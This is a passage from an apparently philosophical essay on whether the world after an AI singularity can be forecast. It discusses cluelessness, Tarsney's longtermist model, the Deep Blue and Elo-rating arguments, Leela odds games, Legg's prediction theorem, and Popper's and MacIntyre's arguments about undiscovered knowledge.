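Suppose a government can choose a cautious policy or a hasty one, and the later world will be worth either 100 or −100. The expected value of a policy is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. With vacuous credences about the result, the expected value of each policy ranges from −100 to 100. Some of the probability assignments these credences allow give the cautious policy the higher expected value, and others give it to the hasty one. On a common rule for imprecise credences, we should prefer an option only if it has the higher expected value on every assignment, so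 we should prefer neither policy. If the cautious policy also brings a benefit worth 1 today, the hasty policy is still far better on some assignments, so the rule still favours neither. With equal probabilities, both policies would have an expected value of zero in the later world, and the benefit today would make the cautious policy better.

Bostrom's point applies only to reasons for acting that depend on what the world is like after the transition. Someone who believes that world is totally unpredictable can still try to prevent deaths during the transition, or keep a promise. The point shows that wrongly accepting the claim of total unpredictability would be harmful, but not that the claim is false, since wanting to influence the future doesn't make it foreseeable.

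Philosophers call a more general form of this worry cluelessness. Greaves's example is somebody who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and through them many more, until it changes which children some couples conceive. Each child then spends a lifetime doing things that another child would not have done. Greaves argues that we can't expect these effects to fade. They won't actually cancel out either, because the sum of many independent gains and losses tends to grow in size with the square root of their number. So we should never be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping the old lady will turn out for the best.

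Greaves nevertheless thinks that this kind of cluelessness is harmless. Helping the old lady could lead to a better or a worse set of children than not helping, and we have no more reason to expect one than the other. If we give the two possibilities equal credence, they cancel exactly when we compare expected values, so helping comes out ahead because it benefits the old lady. This reasoning again uses the principle of indifference, which Greaves defends for cases like this one, where any remote effect that helping might have could just as easily result from not helping.

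Decisions about how to steer the transition are usually different. Slowing the development of powerful AI might give researchers time to make it safe, or it might give the lead to people who care less about safety. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness: there are reasons to expect each option to have systematically better effects than the other, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Those reasons are not symmetric, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply.

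One response is to make the best estimate we can and act on it. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, reports that Greaves allowed this might be correct. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, Lewis adds, called it naive, arguing that no single number or probability distribution can reasonably sum up such deep uncertainty. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, distinguishes having no idea what to do from facing a wide range of possible results. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces a wide range of results but is not clueless, because he can calculate the average result.

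### DiGiovanni's argument and the defence of best guesses

In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni argued that anyone who wants to do what is best for everybody, impartially and across all time, is clueless about every choice. A later summary of his case, also titled *Cluelessness*, starts from the premise that if we understand the possible consequences of two actions only very coarsely, we have no argument for expecting either to be better, or for expecting them to be equally good. It adds that our understanding is that coarse for any pair of actions, because many of the consequences have never occurred to us in any detail. It concludes that we are never justified in preferring one action to another on the basis of all its consequences.

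DiGiovanni does not think this affects everyday decisions. We don't worry that a sandwich will lead to disaster for the person who eats it, because we understand roughly what sandwiches do and we have eaten a lot of them.

Defenders of best guesses reply that this exception undermines the argument. By definition, we can't inspect the possibilities we are unaware of, so nobody can show that there are fewer of them for sandwiches than for the far future. If we may trust our judgement about lunch anyway, the defenders see no point on the scale from dice to elections to the distant future at which we must stop trusting it. This is a fair objection to a sharp boundary, but we have far more evidence about sandwiches, since people have eaten billions of them, than about a transition that nobody has yet seen.

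They also argue that people can have good reasons they can't state. Mathematicians, for example, often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. But mathematicians find out fairly often whether their hunches were right and can learn which to trust, while forecasters of the post-transition world have had no such practice.

A third reply is that the effects we haven't thought of cancel out in expectation. Critics of this reply ask us to imagine two piles of objects, with quite strong but conflicting evidence about which is heavier. A light wind then blows a little dust from the second pile onto the first. If the earlier evidence had put the probability at exactly 50 per cent, we should now bet that the first pile is heavier. Most people feel that the dust doesn't settle which pile is heavier, which suggests that their credence was never exactly 50 per cent. A defender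 of precise credences can insist that the bet is right, since someone who had to choose a pile would do no worse by taking the dust into account.

Even if DiGiovanni is right, total unpredictability does not follow. A forecaster might put the probability of expansion into space after the transition between 0.6 and 0.9, yet have no idea whether a given policy would raise or lower it by a hundredth. Total unpredictability implies that we are clueless about how to improve the later world, but we could be clueless about that and still foresee a good deal.

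### A model in which influence fades

DiGiovanni's argument leaves open how fast our ability to predictably influence the future declines as we look further ahead. Tarsney models this decline in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, assuming that rational people have precise probabilities. He suspects that the difficulty is a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of power. Somebody who knew the chances of every outcome could write instructions for the world's leaders and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow the instructions.

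In the model, a donor has $1 million. She can spend it on public health in poor countries, which Tarsney estimates would yield 10,000 years of healthy life, or on reducing the risk that civilisation ends within the next thousand years. To estimate the effect of the second option, he supposes that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. The donor's money buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion. He regards this estimate as far too pessimistic, and chose it to bias the comparison against his own side.

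If the money does save civilisation, the benefit lasts until what Tarsney calls a nullifying event removes the difference the money made. A later catastrophe might destroy the saved civilisation, or another civilisation might have arisen anyway if the first had died out. If such events occur at a constant average rate of *r* per year, the probability that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). At a rate of one per 10,000 years, the benefit has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand, and a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of lasting a hundred thousand.

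The expected value of the donation is the increase in the chance of survival multiplied by the total value of civilisation over all later times, with the value at each time weighted by the probability that no nullifying event has happened yet. Tarsney considers two futures. In one, people stay on Earth and the value of civilisation remains constant. In the other, they settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and civilisation's value grows roughly with the cube of time, because the number of stars inside a sphere expanding at a steady speed grows that way. The table gives the expected value of reducing the risk as a multiple of the value of the health programme.

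| Average rate of nullifying events | If people settle the stars | If people stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| One per 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| One per 1,000 years | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| One per 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| One per 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| One per million years | 47 million | 0.012 |

Reducing the risk is the better choice if people settle the stars and *r* is below 0.000135, or about one event every 7,400 years. If they stay on Earth, *r* has to be below 0.000000012, or about one every 83 million years. Tarsney thinks *r* could plausibly be below the first threshold, though not obviously, and considers the second extremely demanding. Very low rates would be most likely if civilisation reached lock-in, a state in which its main features persist for a very long time.

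Influence in this model fades gradually and never drops to zero at a particular date, which is closer to Hanson's fog than to Vinge's wall. We can add something like a wall by supposing that a transition at the start of the period has a 99 per cent chance of wiping out the donor's influence. This divides every figure in the table by a hundred. With settlement of the stars and one nullifying event per 100,000 years, reducing the risk is still worth 330 times as much as the health programme. For the health programme to be worth more in that case, the transition would need more than a 99.997 per cent chance of wiping out her influence.

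Since nobody knows *r*, or whether people will ever leave Earth, Tarsney also asks how much confidence the argument needs. Suppose we give a probability of one in a thousand to settlement of the stars and, if that happens, another one in a thousand to a rate no higher than one event per million years. The combined probability of one in a million is enough to make reducing the risk at least 47 times as valuable as the health programme. But nearly all of this value comes from very improbable outcomes with enormous stakes, and Tarsney admits that a sensible person may not want to base the decision on them. People also disagree greatly about the probabilities. One of his anonymous reviewers suggested that some of the more ambitious scenarios might have a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

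Someone who believes the future is totally unpredictable will reject the model, because she denies that anyone can have warranted probabilities for such things. DiGiovanni makes a narrower objection, to Tarsney's assumption that the donor's money makes survival more likely rather than less. Tarsney assumes this because otherwise the donor would not consider giving. If she can't tell which effect her money has, it might change the chance of survival by anything from minus one in 50 trillion to plus one in 50 trillion. If humanity settles the stars and nullifying events occur once per million years, her donation might then do as much good as 47 million health programmes, or an equal amount of harm. A more stable future would increase both the possible good and the possible harm without helping her tell which to expect.

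## Whether a smarter mind can be predicted

People who think we can forecast nothing about the world after a singularity often rely on an argument about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky presented this argument as the case for the strong Event Horizon claim.

### The Deep Blue argument

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose you could foresee the move Deep Blue would make in any position.
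2. Then you could make those moves yourself, and so play at least as well as Deep Blue.
3. You can't play that well.
4. So you can't foresee Deep Blue's move in every position.
5. Minds much more capable than ours will outclass us at most things, as Deep Blue outclasses us at chess.
6. So we can't foresee everything those minds will do.
7. So we can't forecast anything about the world after they arrive.

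The reasoning holds through step 4, but that step shows only that you can't foresee every move. If Deep Blue is in check and has one legal reply, a beginner can foresee it. We can even predict what a machine that far outclasses us will do if we already know something it has to work out. Someone who multiplies two very large prime numbers and gives the product to a factoring machine knows what the machine will answer, although he could never have factored the number himself.

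Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article on a wiki about mathematics and AI safety, states the general rule behind step 6. The rule is that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. It doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, where most adults can learn never to lose. A superintelligence can't improve on perfect play, so it will choose one of the moves that don't lose, and we can list those moves in advance. We can also predict that it will draw against a competent child.

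Arbital adds that the rule applies to people who predict "without machine aid". A reader objected in a comment that we could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program with pencil and paper. That is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who checked one position a second without sleeping would need more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its computation. A faster computer with a copy of the program could predict the moves in time. However, nobody can use this method to predict what happens after the transition, because running a superhuman mind's program would create that mind.

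Most of what matters in the world is more like chess than noughts and crosses, so step 6 is plausible. If the new minds design power stations, we should not expect to predict the designs. The Deep Blue argument supports this restricted unpredictability well. The problem is in step 7, which moves from the actions of the new minds to everything that results from them.

### Moves and results

An amateur playing Deep Blue has little idea where its pieces will be after twenty moves, but he can be almost certain that he will lose. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a smarter agent's exact actions but confident of their result. Arbital points out that as a chess program gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. The idea is named after Vinge, but it counts against his claim that everything beyond the singularity is unknowable.

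Chess players have a formula for this confidence. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.

| Rating gap D | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
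| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 600 | 0.97 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−1)), or about 0.91. This is not quite the probability of winning, because a draw counts as half a point. A player can score 91 points in 100 games with 91 wins and 9 losses, or with 82 wins and 18 draws. The formula doesn't include openings, tactics or any particular move, so somebody who doesn't know how the pieces move could use it to make a good forecast.

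Grandmaster Andrew Tang's match against Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine that learned by playing against itself, ended with a score close to one of these figures. The website Lichess reported that Tang won one game and drew six, for 4 points out of a possible 44, so Leela scored 0.91. This doesn't test the formula, because nobody had measured the gap between the two beforehand. But Tang had not liked his chances, because he had seen Leela's results against another master. He made a sound forecast from its record even though he couldn't foresee its moves.

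Strong favourites sometimes lose. In 2026 a young Thai player rated 1858, Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, beat the elite grandmaster Andrey Esipenko, in a game covered by ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026). If we put Esipenko's rating at 2700, the formula gives his opponent an expected score of about 0.008, or one point in 128 games. ChessBase's *Greatest Olympiad Underdogs* (2026) includes a win by a player rated almost 600 points below the opponent, who should score about three points in a hundred games at that rating difference. These results are consistent with the forecasts, which allow for occasional upsets. People collect such games because they are upsets, so we can't use the collections to estimate how often upsets happen.

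### An opponent who moves at random

A forecast of a chess game's result need not be a summary of forecasts of its moves. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every move it might make, and that a second machine picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. In any given position, you would be equally uncertain about the two machines' next moves and would bet on them in the same way.

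You should still expect very different results. If the lottery gives the second machine a 5 per cent chance of a disastrous blunder at each move, its chance of getting through 40 moves without one is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. A competent player can wait for the blunder and win. Deep Blue won't make those blunders, even though you gave those moves the same probability as the lottery does. If you had known which moves were blunders, you would have given them a much lower probability for Deep Blue.

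A surprising move from Deep Blue should make you more worried, because it may have found something you missed, while one from the lottery machine should probably make you more hopeful. The difference is that you know Deep Blue selects moves because they lead towards winning positions. This also helps you forecast how the game will end, which no list of probabilities for single moves includes. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the result from the moves, but the rest of us have to rely on what we know about how Deep Blue chooses.

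The lottery machine also shows why the word "unpredictable" should be used carefully. A smarter mind's actions may look random to us, but it would be a mistake to forecast their results as if the actions were random.

### Games with a handicap

The Elo formula assumes that both players start with the same pieces. To predict the outcome of a contest between two minds, a forecaster needs to know what each starts with, even if one is much more capable. Chess odds games, in which the stronger player starts without a piece, offer some evidence on how much this matters.

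Leela's developers have trained versions of the engine especially for this. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest human players, has played matches at three handicaps. Kaufman reported the results in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The last column of the table shows the rating gap that would produce the same score in ordinary chess, calculated from the score with the Elo formula.

| Piece Leela starts without | Speed of play | Leela's score | Equivalent rating gap |
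|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | 14 out of 16 | about 340 |
| Rook | Blitz | 9.5 out of 14 | about 130 |
| Queen | Bullet | Drawn match | 0 |

Blitz here gives each player three minutes for the game plus two seconds a move, and bullet is faster. The rows are not strictly comparable, because bullet favours the engine, Nakamura had the first move in eight of the rook games, and Leela ran on better hardware for that match than before. Still, the direction is clear. In a forum thread about the knight match, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), one participant was pretty sure that the same program would win every game of ordinary chess against any human, though it might concede a draw over many thousands of games. So the forecast for much the same two minds ranges from a near-certain win to an even match, depending on the starting position.

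Thinking time is also a resource. Awonder Liang, a grandmaster rated 2687, was the highest-rated player on record to accept knight odds from an engine, according to *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. By the scores that the Leela Chess Zero project (2025) published, Leela took 8 points out of 10 against him in blitz but only 1½ out of 4 in the slower games. Four games are too few to prove much, but the developers expected this pattern because extra time helps the weaker player much more than the stronger one, as *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains. Any human who can win at knight odds when given long enough therefore has some "fair time control", at which the two sides have equal chances.

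The handicap also changes how the engine plays. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that in odds games, finding the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension, even if that means losing another pawn or two. An observer who expected Leela to play the objectively best move would therefore often be wrong. The method works well against people. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), no human with an extra rook won a game while playing below 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by another engine, and some who reached 90 to 92 per cent lost.

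These games show that great skill can overcome a large initial disadvantage, so it would be rash to forecast that people will stay in control through the transition merely because they start with nearly all the factories and armies. But skill can't overcome every disadvantage. A chess player with only a king left can never give checkmate. The comparison with chess is also imperfect, because a smarter mind could borrow or buy resources, or persuade people to hand them over, while a chess player can't get extra pieces in any of these ways.

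### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the Deep Blue argument into a proof about superintelligence. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

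The conclusion depends on what "accurately" means. A person can predict one decision correctly without being as smart as the mind that made it, as a beginner does when she foresees a forced move in chess. Yampolskiy's contradiction follows only if she can predict every decision, without help and in time to act on it. This reading fits his definition of unpredictability, which is that we can't "precisely and consistently" predict a system's specific actions, even if we know its final goals. The proof therefore establishes roughly what Vinge's principle does. Yampolskiy says that it doesn't rule out statistical predictions that do better than chance. He also notes that Deep Blue's developers could predict that it would try to win, though they couldn't predict its moves.

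As a rule of thumb, he adds, our surprise at an agent's actions is roughly proportional to how much smarter it is than we are. This can hold only up to a point. If a player has 30 legal moves and an observer considers each equally likely, any move gives the observer log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits of information, whether the player is a grandmaster or a superintelligence. When a beginner watches a good club player, her uncertainty about the moves is already near its maximum. A further thousand rating points can add very little to it, though they make the result much more certain.

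Yampolskiy concludes from his proof that AI can never be 100 per cent safe. This conclusion also requires the premise that a system is completely safe only if we can predict everything it does. People do not apply this standard to pressure cookers, for example. Yampolskiy also cites work on simple computer models whose fine detail nobody can predict without running them step by step, but whose large-scale behaviour follows simpler rules. His proof doesn't address whether a superintelligence's large-scale behaviour would follow simpler rules too.

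### Legg's theorem

A theorem that the computer scientist Shane Legg proved in 2006 sets a more exact limit on prediction. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg considers a program that reads the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. The program learns to predict the sequence if, after some finite number of mistakes, it is always right. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that does the same job. (Both figures depend slightly on the choice of programming language.)

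Legg proved that any predictor able to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*. In symbols, if K(*p*) is the complexity of the predictor *p*, then

K(*p*) > *n* − *c*,

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *n*.

For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier digits. The program that generates this sequence contains only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n*, this sequence must have a complexity above *n*, so the predictor's own complexity can't be much below *n*. Guessing with probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, because a similar construction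 yields sequences on which the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

Legg also shows that simple minds can sometimes predict complex ones. For example, a sequence of a million random digits followed by 0s forever is very complex, but a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it, because it is never wrong after the millionth digit. The theorem limits only predictors that have to succeed on every sequence up to a given complexity. Forecasters of the post-transition world have an easier job, since they need to be right only about the minds that actually come to exist, and only about some facts.

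When the chess engine Leela plays an average club player at ordinary chess, the results are vastly easier to predict than Leela's moves. A program that reproduces all of the moves has to contain the millions of numbers in Leela's neural network, but someone who predicts a Leela win every time will rarely be wrong.

Some sequences can be learned only by a complex predictor, but Legg found that these sequences are practically impossible to compute. If a program always produces the *n*th digit within 2ⁿ steps, a short predictor with unlimited time can learn its output. By the 300th digit, 2ⁿ is already larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine that anybody could build will keep taking more than 2ⁿ steps. In Legg's setting, a simple predictor can therefore learn the behaviour of every real machine. Forecasting is still difficult because forecasters have neither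 unlimited time nor an endless record to learn from, not because the machine is complex.

In practice, a mind that can run our forecasting method can act like the spiteful sequence and defy our forecasts whenever it chooses, since reversing a guess takes almost no effort. If a government announced when it expected a rival machine to act, the machine could wait a day. But when the forecast action is the best one available, defying the forecast leaves the machine worse off. If you predict that Leela will recapture after losing its queen, it can prove you wrong only by playing on a queen down. An agent with goals will usually want to do well more than it wants to surprise us, so our safest forecasts concern outcomes it would go to great lengths to avoid.

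### Goldfish, insects and people

Vinge's comparison with goldfish leads to the same conclusion, but it concerns whether we could comprehend the new minds at all. In a message of 19 September 1998, he wrote that the coming change would very likely be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. He accepted that people had coped with earlier technological changes because human minds are flexible, but he thought this would be a greater kind of change.

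Eugene Leitl, who took the same side on the Extropians list, argued that he could not meaningfully understand a superintelligence, because if he understood a mind, either it was not a superintelligence or he was its equal. He also wrote that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson replied in an email of 22 July 1998 that there is "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and the incomprehensible. Other people fall within that region, since you may be almost certain that a friend will come to your wedding but have no idea what she will say in her speech.

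Hanson's main objection to the goldfish comparison was that it ranks all creatures on a single scale of intelligence, where each is baffling to those well below it. He thought the important difference was whether a mind can think abstractly. A goldfish doesn't understand people because it has no abstract understanding of anything. Humans gained that ability when they acquired general language, which let them express and reason about an enormous range of ideas. A mind that can think abstractly may need new concepts to understand a greater one, but Hanson saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to us. He added that groups of people already understand things that no single member does.

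Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, supported the idea with the theory of computation. Alan Turing showed that a single general-purpose machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper can act as such a machine. Sullivan wrote in an email that same day, "If the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." He admitted that the understanding might come too late to be useful. He compared this to an early computer chip trying to crack the codes of a much later one, which changes its codes every day.

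That admission matters more for forecasting than Sullivan's main point does. A clerk who works through a superhuman mind's program by hand for a million years may reproduce its conclusions without understanding any of them, as a child can do long division without knowing why it works. Hanson may well be right that a superintelligence could explain itself to us, but there won't be one to do so before the transition. Hanson and Sullivan show that we differ from goldfish in a relevant way, but not that we can work out much in advance.

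Vinge had no decisive answer to Hanson but kept his intuition. He also suggested that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence, and might take it for another force of nature. People who misunderstood it that badly might still be able to predict what it did, since people predicted the tides and the seasons for thousands of years with mistaken ideas about what caused them.

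Finney's (1998) insect comparison avoids the argument about understanding because it tests only whether predictions are correct. Besides the butterfly that flees from people, he mentioned lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches, which have long thrived alongside humans although they can't represent anything about human society.

Finney chose insects that do well, but moths fly around lamps until they burn or exhaust themselves, and many insects readily eat poisoned bait. The butterfly can escape people because its ancestors had escaped other large animals for millions of years before they met us. The moth fails because its ancestors never encountered anything like a lamp. If the comparison is a guide, our forecasts about the new minds should be most reliable where those minds resemble things we already know, and least reliable where they create something new. Unlike the moth, we can notice when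 something is new and become less confident in our forecasts.

### What a forecast of results requires

We can forecast that Leela will beat an amateur because several conditions hold at once, and after a singularity some of them may not.

We have to know what the smarter agent is trying to achieve. Suppose that Leela would score 0.99 if it played to win and 0.01 if it played to lose, and that you don't know which it is doing. If you are 90 per cent sure that it is playing to win, its expected score is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.89. If you think the two are equally likely, its expected score is 0.5, and its skill doesn't help you predict who will win, though you can still predict that the game will be one-sided. There is little doubt about a chess program's goal, since its designers built it to win at chess, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) notes that even the best one "will not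 generally do anything but play chess". The book adds that a more general system may have goals that relate only indirectly to its training. A later section discusses how people might know the goals of such systems.

The agent's advantage also has to be large, and it has to matter in the task. Minds much more capable than ours have a large advantage over us by the definition of a singularity. But that advantage doesn't help at a fair roulette wheel, and in noughts and crosses it can't get more than a draw against a careful opponent. The odds games show that we must also weigh the advantage against the resources and time each side has. Chess players have measured all this over millions of games. Nobody has a rating for a mind that doesn't exist yet, so a forecast about one has to rest on a rougher judgement that its advantage will be overwhelming.

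Finally, the agent must have no equal opponent. When Leela plays a copy of itself, the rating gap is zero and each side's expected score is 0.5, however strong they are. If two superintelligences want incompatible things, we can't predict from their goals alone which will get its way. We might still predict some features of the contest, such as that neither will give away something valuable for nothing. Economists make forecasts about rival firms on much the same basis.

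## Undiscovered knowledge and runaway growth as barriers to prediction

Some arguments against forecasting the post-transition world are based on discoveries nobody has made yet, accelerating growth, or tiny disturbances that grow into large ones. These arguments don't depend on differences in intelligence, so they would apply even if superhuman minds turned out to be easy to understand.

### Popper's argument from knowledge

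In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked theories, such as Marxism, that claim to have found laws of historical development and use them to foretell the next stage of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from his preface, which he thought refuted all such theories "for strictly logical reasons":

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
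2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.

Few people would dispute the first premise. It should hold even more strongly after a singularity, because the faster discoveries come, the more of what happens will depend on them.

Popper thought the second premise was convincing on its own, since we can't anticipate today what we will only know tomorrow. If somebody in 1957 had known exactly what the internet would be and how it would work, the internet would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

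Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. Imagine a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. He hasn't shown that the exam contains any such questions. In the same way, Popper's definition doesn't show that there will be any new knowledge. The objection is logically correct but barely weakens Popper's argument, because the past gives us excellent reason to expect new knowledge, as the critic concedes. The article mentions a stronger counterexample only in passing. Early in the twentieth century, some people correctly predicted television without having the future knowledge needed to make a television set.

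Popper's short argument also overlooks the difference between understanding a claim and knowing that it is true. Mathematicians could state Fermat's Last Theorem for some 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. In 1980, a mathematician could reasonably have given a credence of 0.7 to somebody proving it within fifty years. If she had been certain that somebody would, she would also have had to be certain that the theorem was true, since nobody can prove a falsehood. Complete confidence in a particular discovery therefore requires accepting the result in advance, as Popper's argument suggests, but a credence of 0.7 doesn't.

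Popper also had a longer proof, which concludes that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a machine that tries to work out today what it will announce tomorrow has to do tomorrow's calculation today, so the result is no longer a future one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he inferred that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. The proof leaves open whether a faster predictor outside the society could do so, but people before the transition have no such predictor.

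### Inventing the wheel in order to predict it

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed the argument with a story he credited to Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that the idea of predicting a radically new concept makes no sense, because predicting the concept would require stating it.

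MacIntyre included the word "radically" to answer an obvious objection, that people imagined flying machines long before anybody built one. Anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two ideas, so he did not count the flying machine as radically new. His argument therefore doesn't apply to the many inventions that combine existing ideas.

In general, we can forecast that there will be a discovery, or what it will do, without being able to say what it is. The Stone Age prophet gets into trouble because he describes how a wheel is made. He could instead have predicted that within ten years somebody would find a way for one person to move a load that then took four. His friend could have checked that prediction, and he would not have had to invent anything to make it. He might also have foreseen some of the consequences, such as people carrying heavy goods further.

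Astronomers made a forecast of this kind in the 1840s. Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory gave for it. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently worked out that an unseen planet could be responsible, and calculated where it should be. Johann Galle looked there from the Berlin observatory and found Neptune. The calculations predicted the planet's existence and position, but not what it was made of or that it had a large moon.

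If every successful forecast of a discovery counts as the discovery itself, the second premise can never be false, and it no longer shows how much we can foresee. A follower of Popper would face this problem if they replied that Adams and Le Verrier had already discovered Neptune by calculation.

We can sometimes know what nobody will ever discover. In 1882, Ferdinand von Lindemann completed the proof that no one can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only compasses and an unmarked ruler. The proof applies even to a superintelligence, so it justifies a forecast about future mathematics, though a negative one.

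The date of a discovery is harder to foresee, but MacIntyre himself noted that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. He counted this among the regularities that make social life partly predictable. Someone who accepts it can forecast, without knowing any of the solutions, that a world with a million times as many researchers would solve some of today's well-defined problems sooner.

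MacIntyre also argued that no program could predict which unproved statements mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. He thought the program would need a general method for telling provable statements from unprovable ones. The logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no such method exists for any system rich enough to include arithmetic. But Church's result rules out only a method that works for every statement. MacIntyre required the program to identify only some of the statements that will be proved, and for some classes of statement this is easy. For example, a computer can list thousands of correct multiplications of large numbers that nobody has yet carried out. These are trivial, and MacIntyre may be right that no program could predict the interesting theorems, but Church's result doesn't show this.

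### What the argument leaves standing

In the same preface, Popper wrote that he had ruled out the prediction of historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. He had no objection to conditional forecasts, which predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, and he thought economists and other social scientists should use them to test their theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought such forecasts were also typical of natural science. Astronomers can predict the dates of eclipses unconditionally because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and Popper thought modern society was clearly none of these.

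So we have to ask, for each forecast about the post-transition world, whether a discovery could overturn it. A single invention could change the design of power stations. The principle that a power station can't put out more energy than it takes in would be false only if physicists were badly wrong about something they have tested for nearly two centuries. That is possible, and Vinge remarked in 1998 that some things we regard as immutable barriers may be misconceptions. This possibility should keep our credence in such a forecast below 1, but it doesn't justify reducing it to zero.

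Popper's argument therefore supports restricted unpredictability, quite strongly if the transition brings discoveries much faster than before. A forecaster in 1900 predicting the year 2000 did not know about antibiotics, transistors or nuclear weapons. If a century's worth of discoveries is made in ten years, a forecaster looking only ten years ahead has the same problem.

### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

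A discovery that nobody can describe is also hard to account for in probabilities, because a forecaster can assign them only to outcomes she has thought of. Before 1895, for instance, a list of the possible causes of a fogged photographic plate would have left out X-rays. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this condition limited awareness.

The usual remedy is to add a catch-all category, "something else". Suppose a forecaster considers three kinds of post-transition world. She gives a credence of 0.3 to one superintelligence being in control, 0.3 to many competing superintelligences, 0.2 to enhanced humans remaining in charge, and the remaining 0.2 to something else. She puts the probability of expansion into space at 0.9 in each of the first three worlds. She has no idea what it would be in a world she hasn't thought of, so she uses the full range from 0 to 1 for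 the catch-all.

Her overall credence in expansion can't be lower than 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, and it can't be higher than 0.72 + 0.2, or 0.92. More generally, if *c* is the probability of the catch-all and *p* is the probability of the forecast in all the other cases, her credence runs from

(1 − *c*)*p* to (1 − *c*)*p* + *c*.

The width of the range is *c*. If she raises the catch-all to 0.5, the range becomes 0.45 to 0.95, which is still a forecast. The range runs from 0 to 1 only if she is certain that every possibility she has thought of is wrong.

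This calculation is also rather pessimistic, because constraints we know about can still apply to a world nobody has thought of. For example, if present physics is right, even a form of government that no human has imagined could not send signals faster than light.

The catch-all has two weaknesses. First, it is difficult to learn about, because to update a credence on new evidence, we have to judge how likely the evidence would be if each possibility were true, and nobody can say how likely anything would be if "something else" were true. Second, we have to choose somehow how much credence to give it.

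In some fields, it is possible to estimate how much remains undiscovered. I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, published a rule for this in 1953 that he credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist has caught 1,000 beetles, and 30 of the species in her collection are represented by one beetle each. The probability that the next beetle belongs to a species she hasn't caught before is then about 30 in 1,000, or 3 per cent. The rule works because the species she has caught only once indicate how many others she has missed. But it assumes that the next beetle comes from the same forest, and a singularity is supposed to change conditions so much that earlier observations would no longer be representative.

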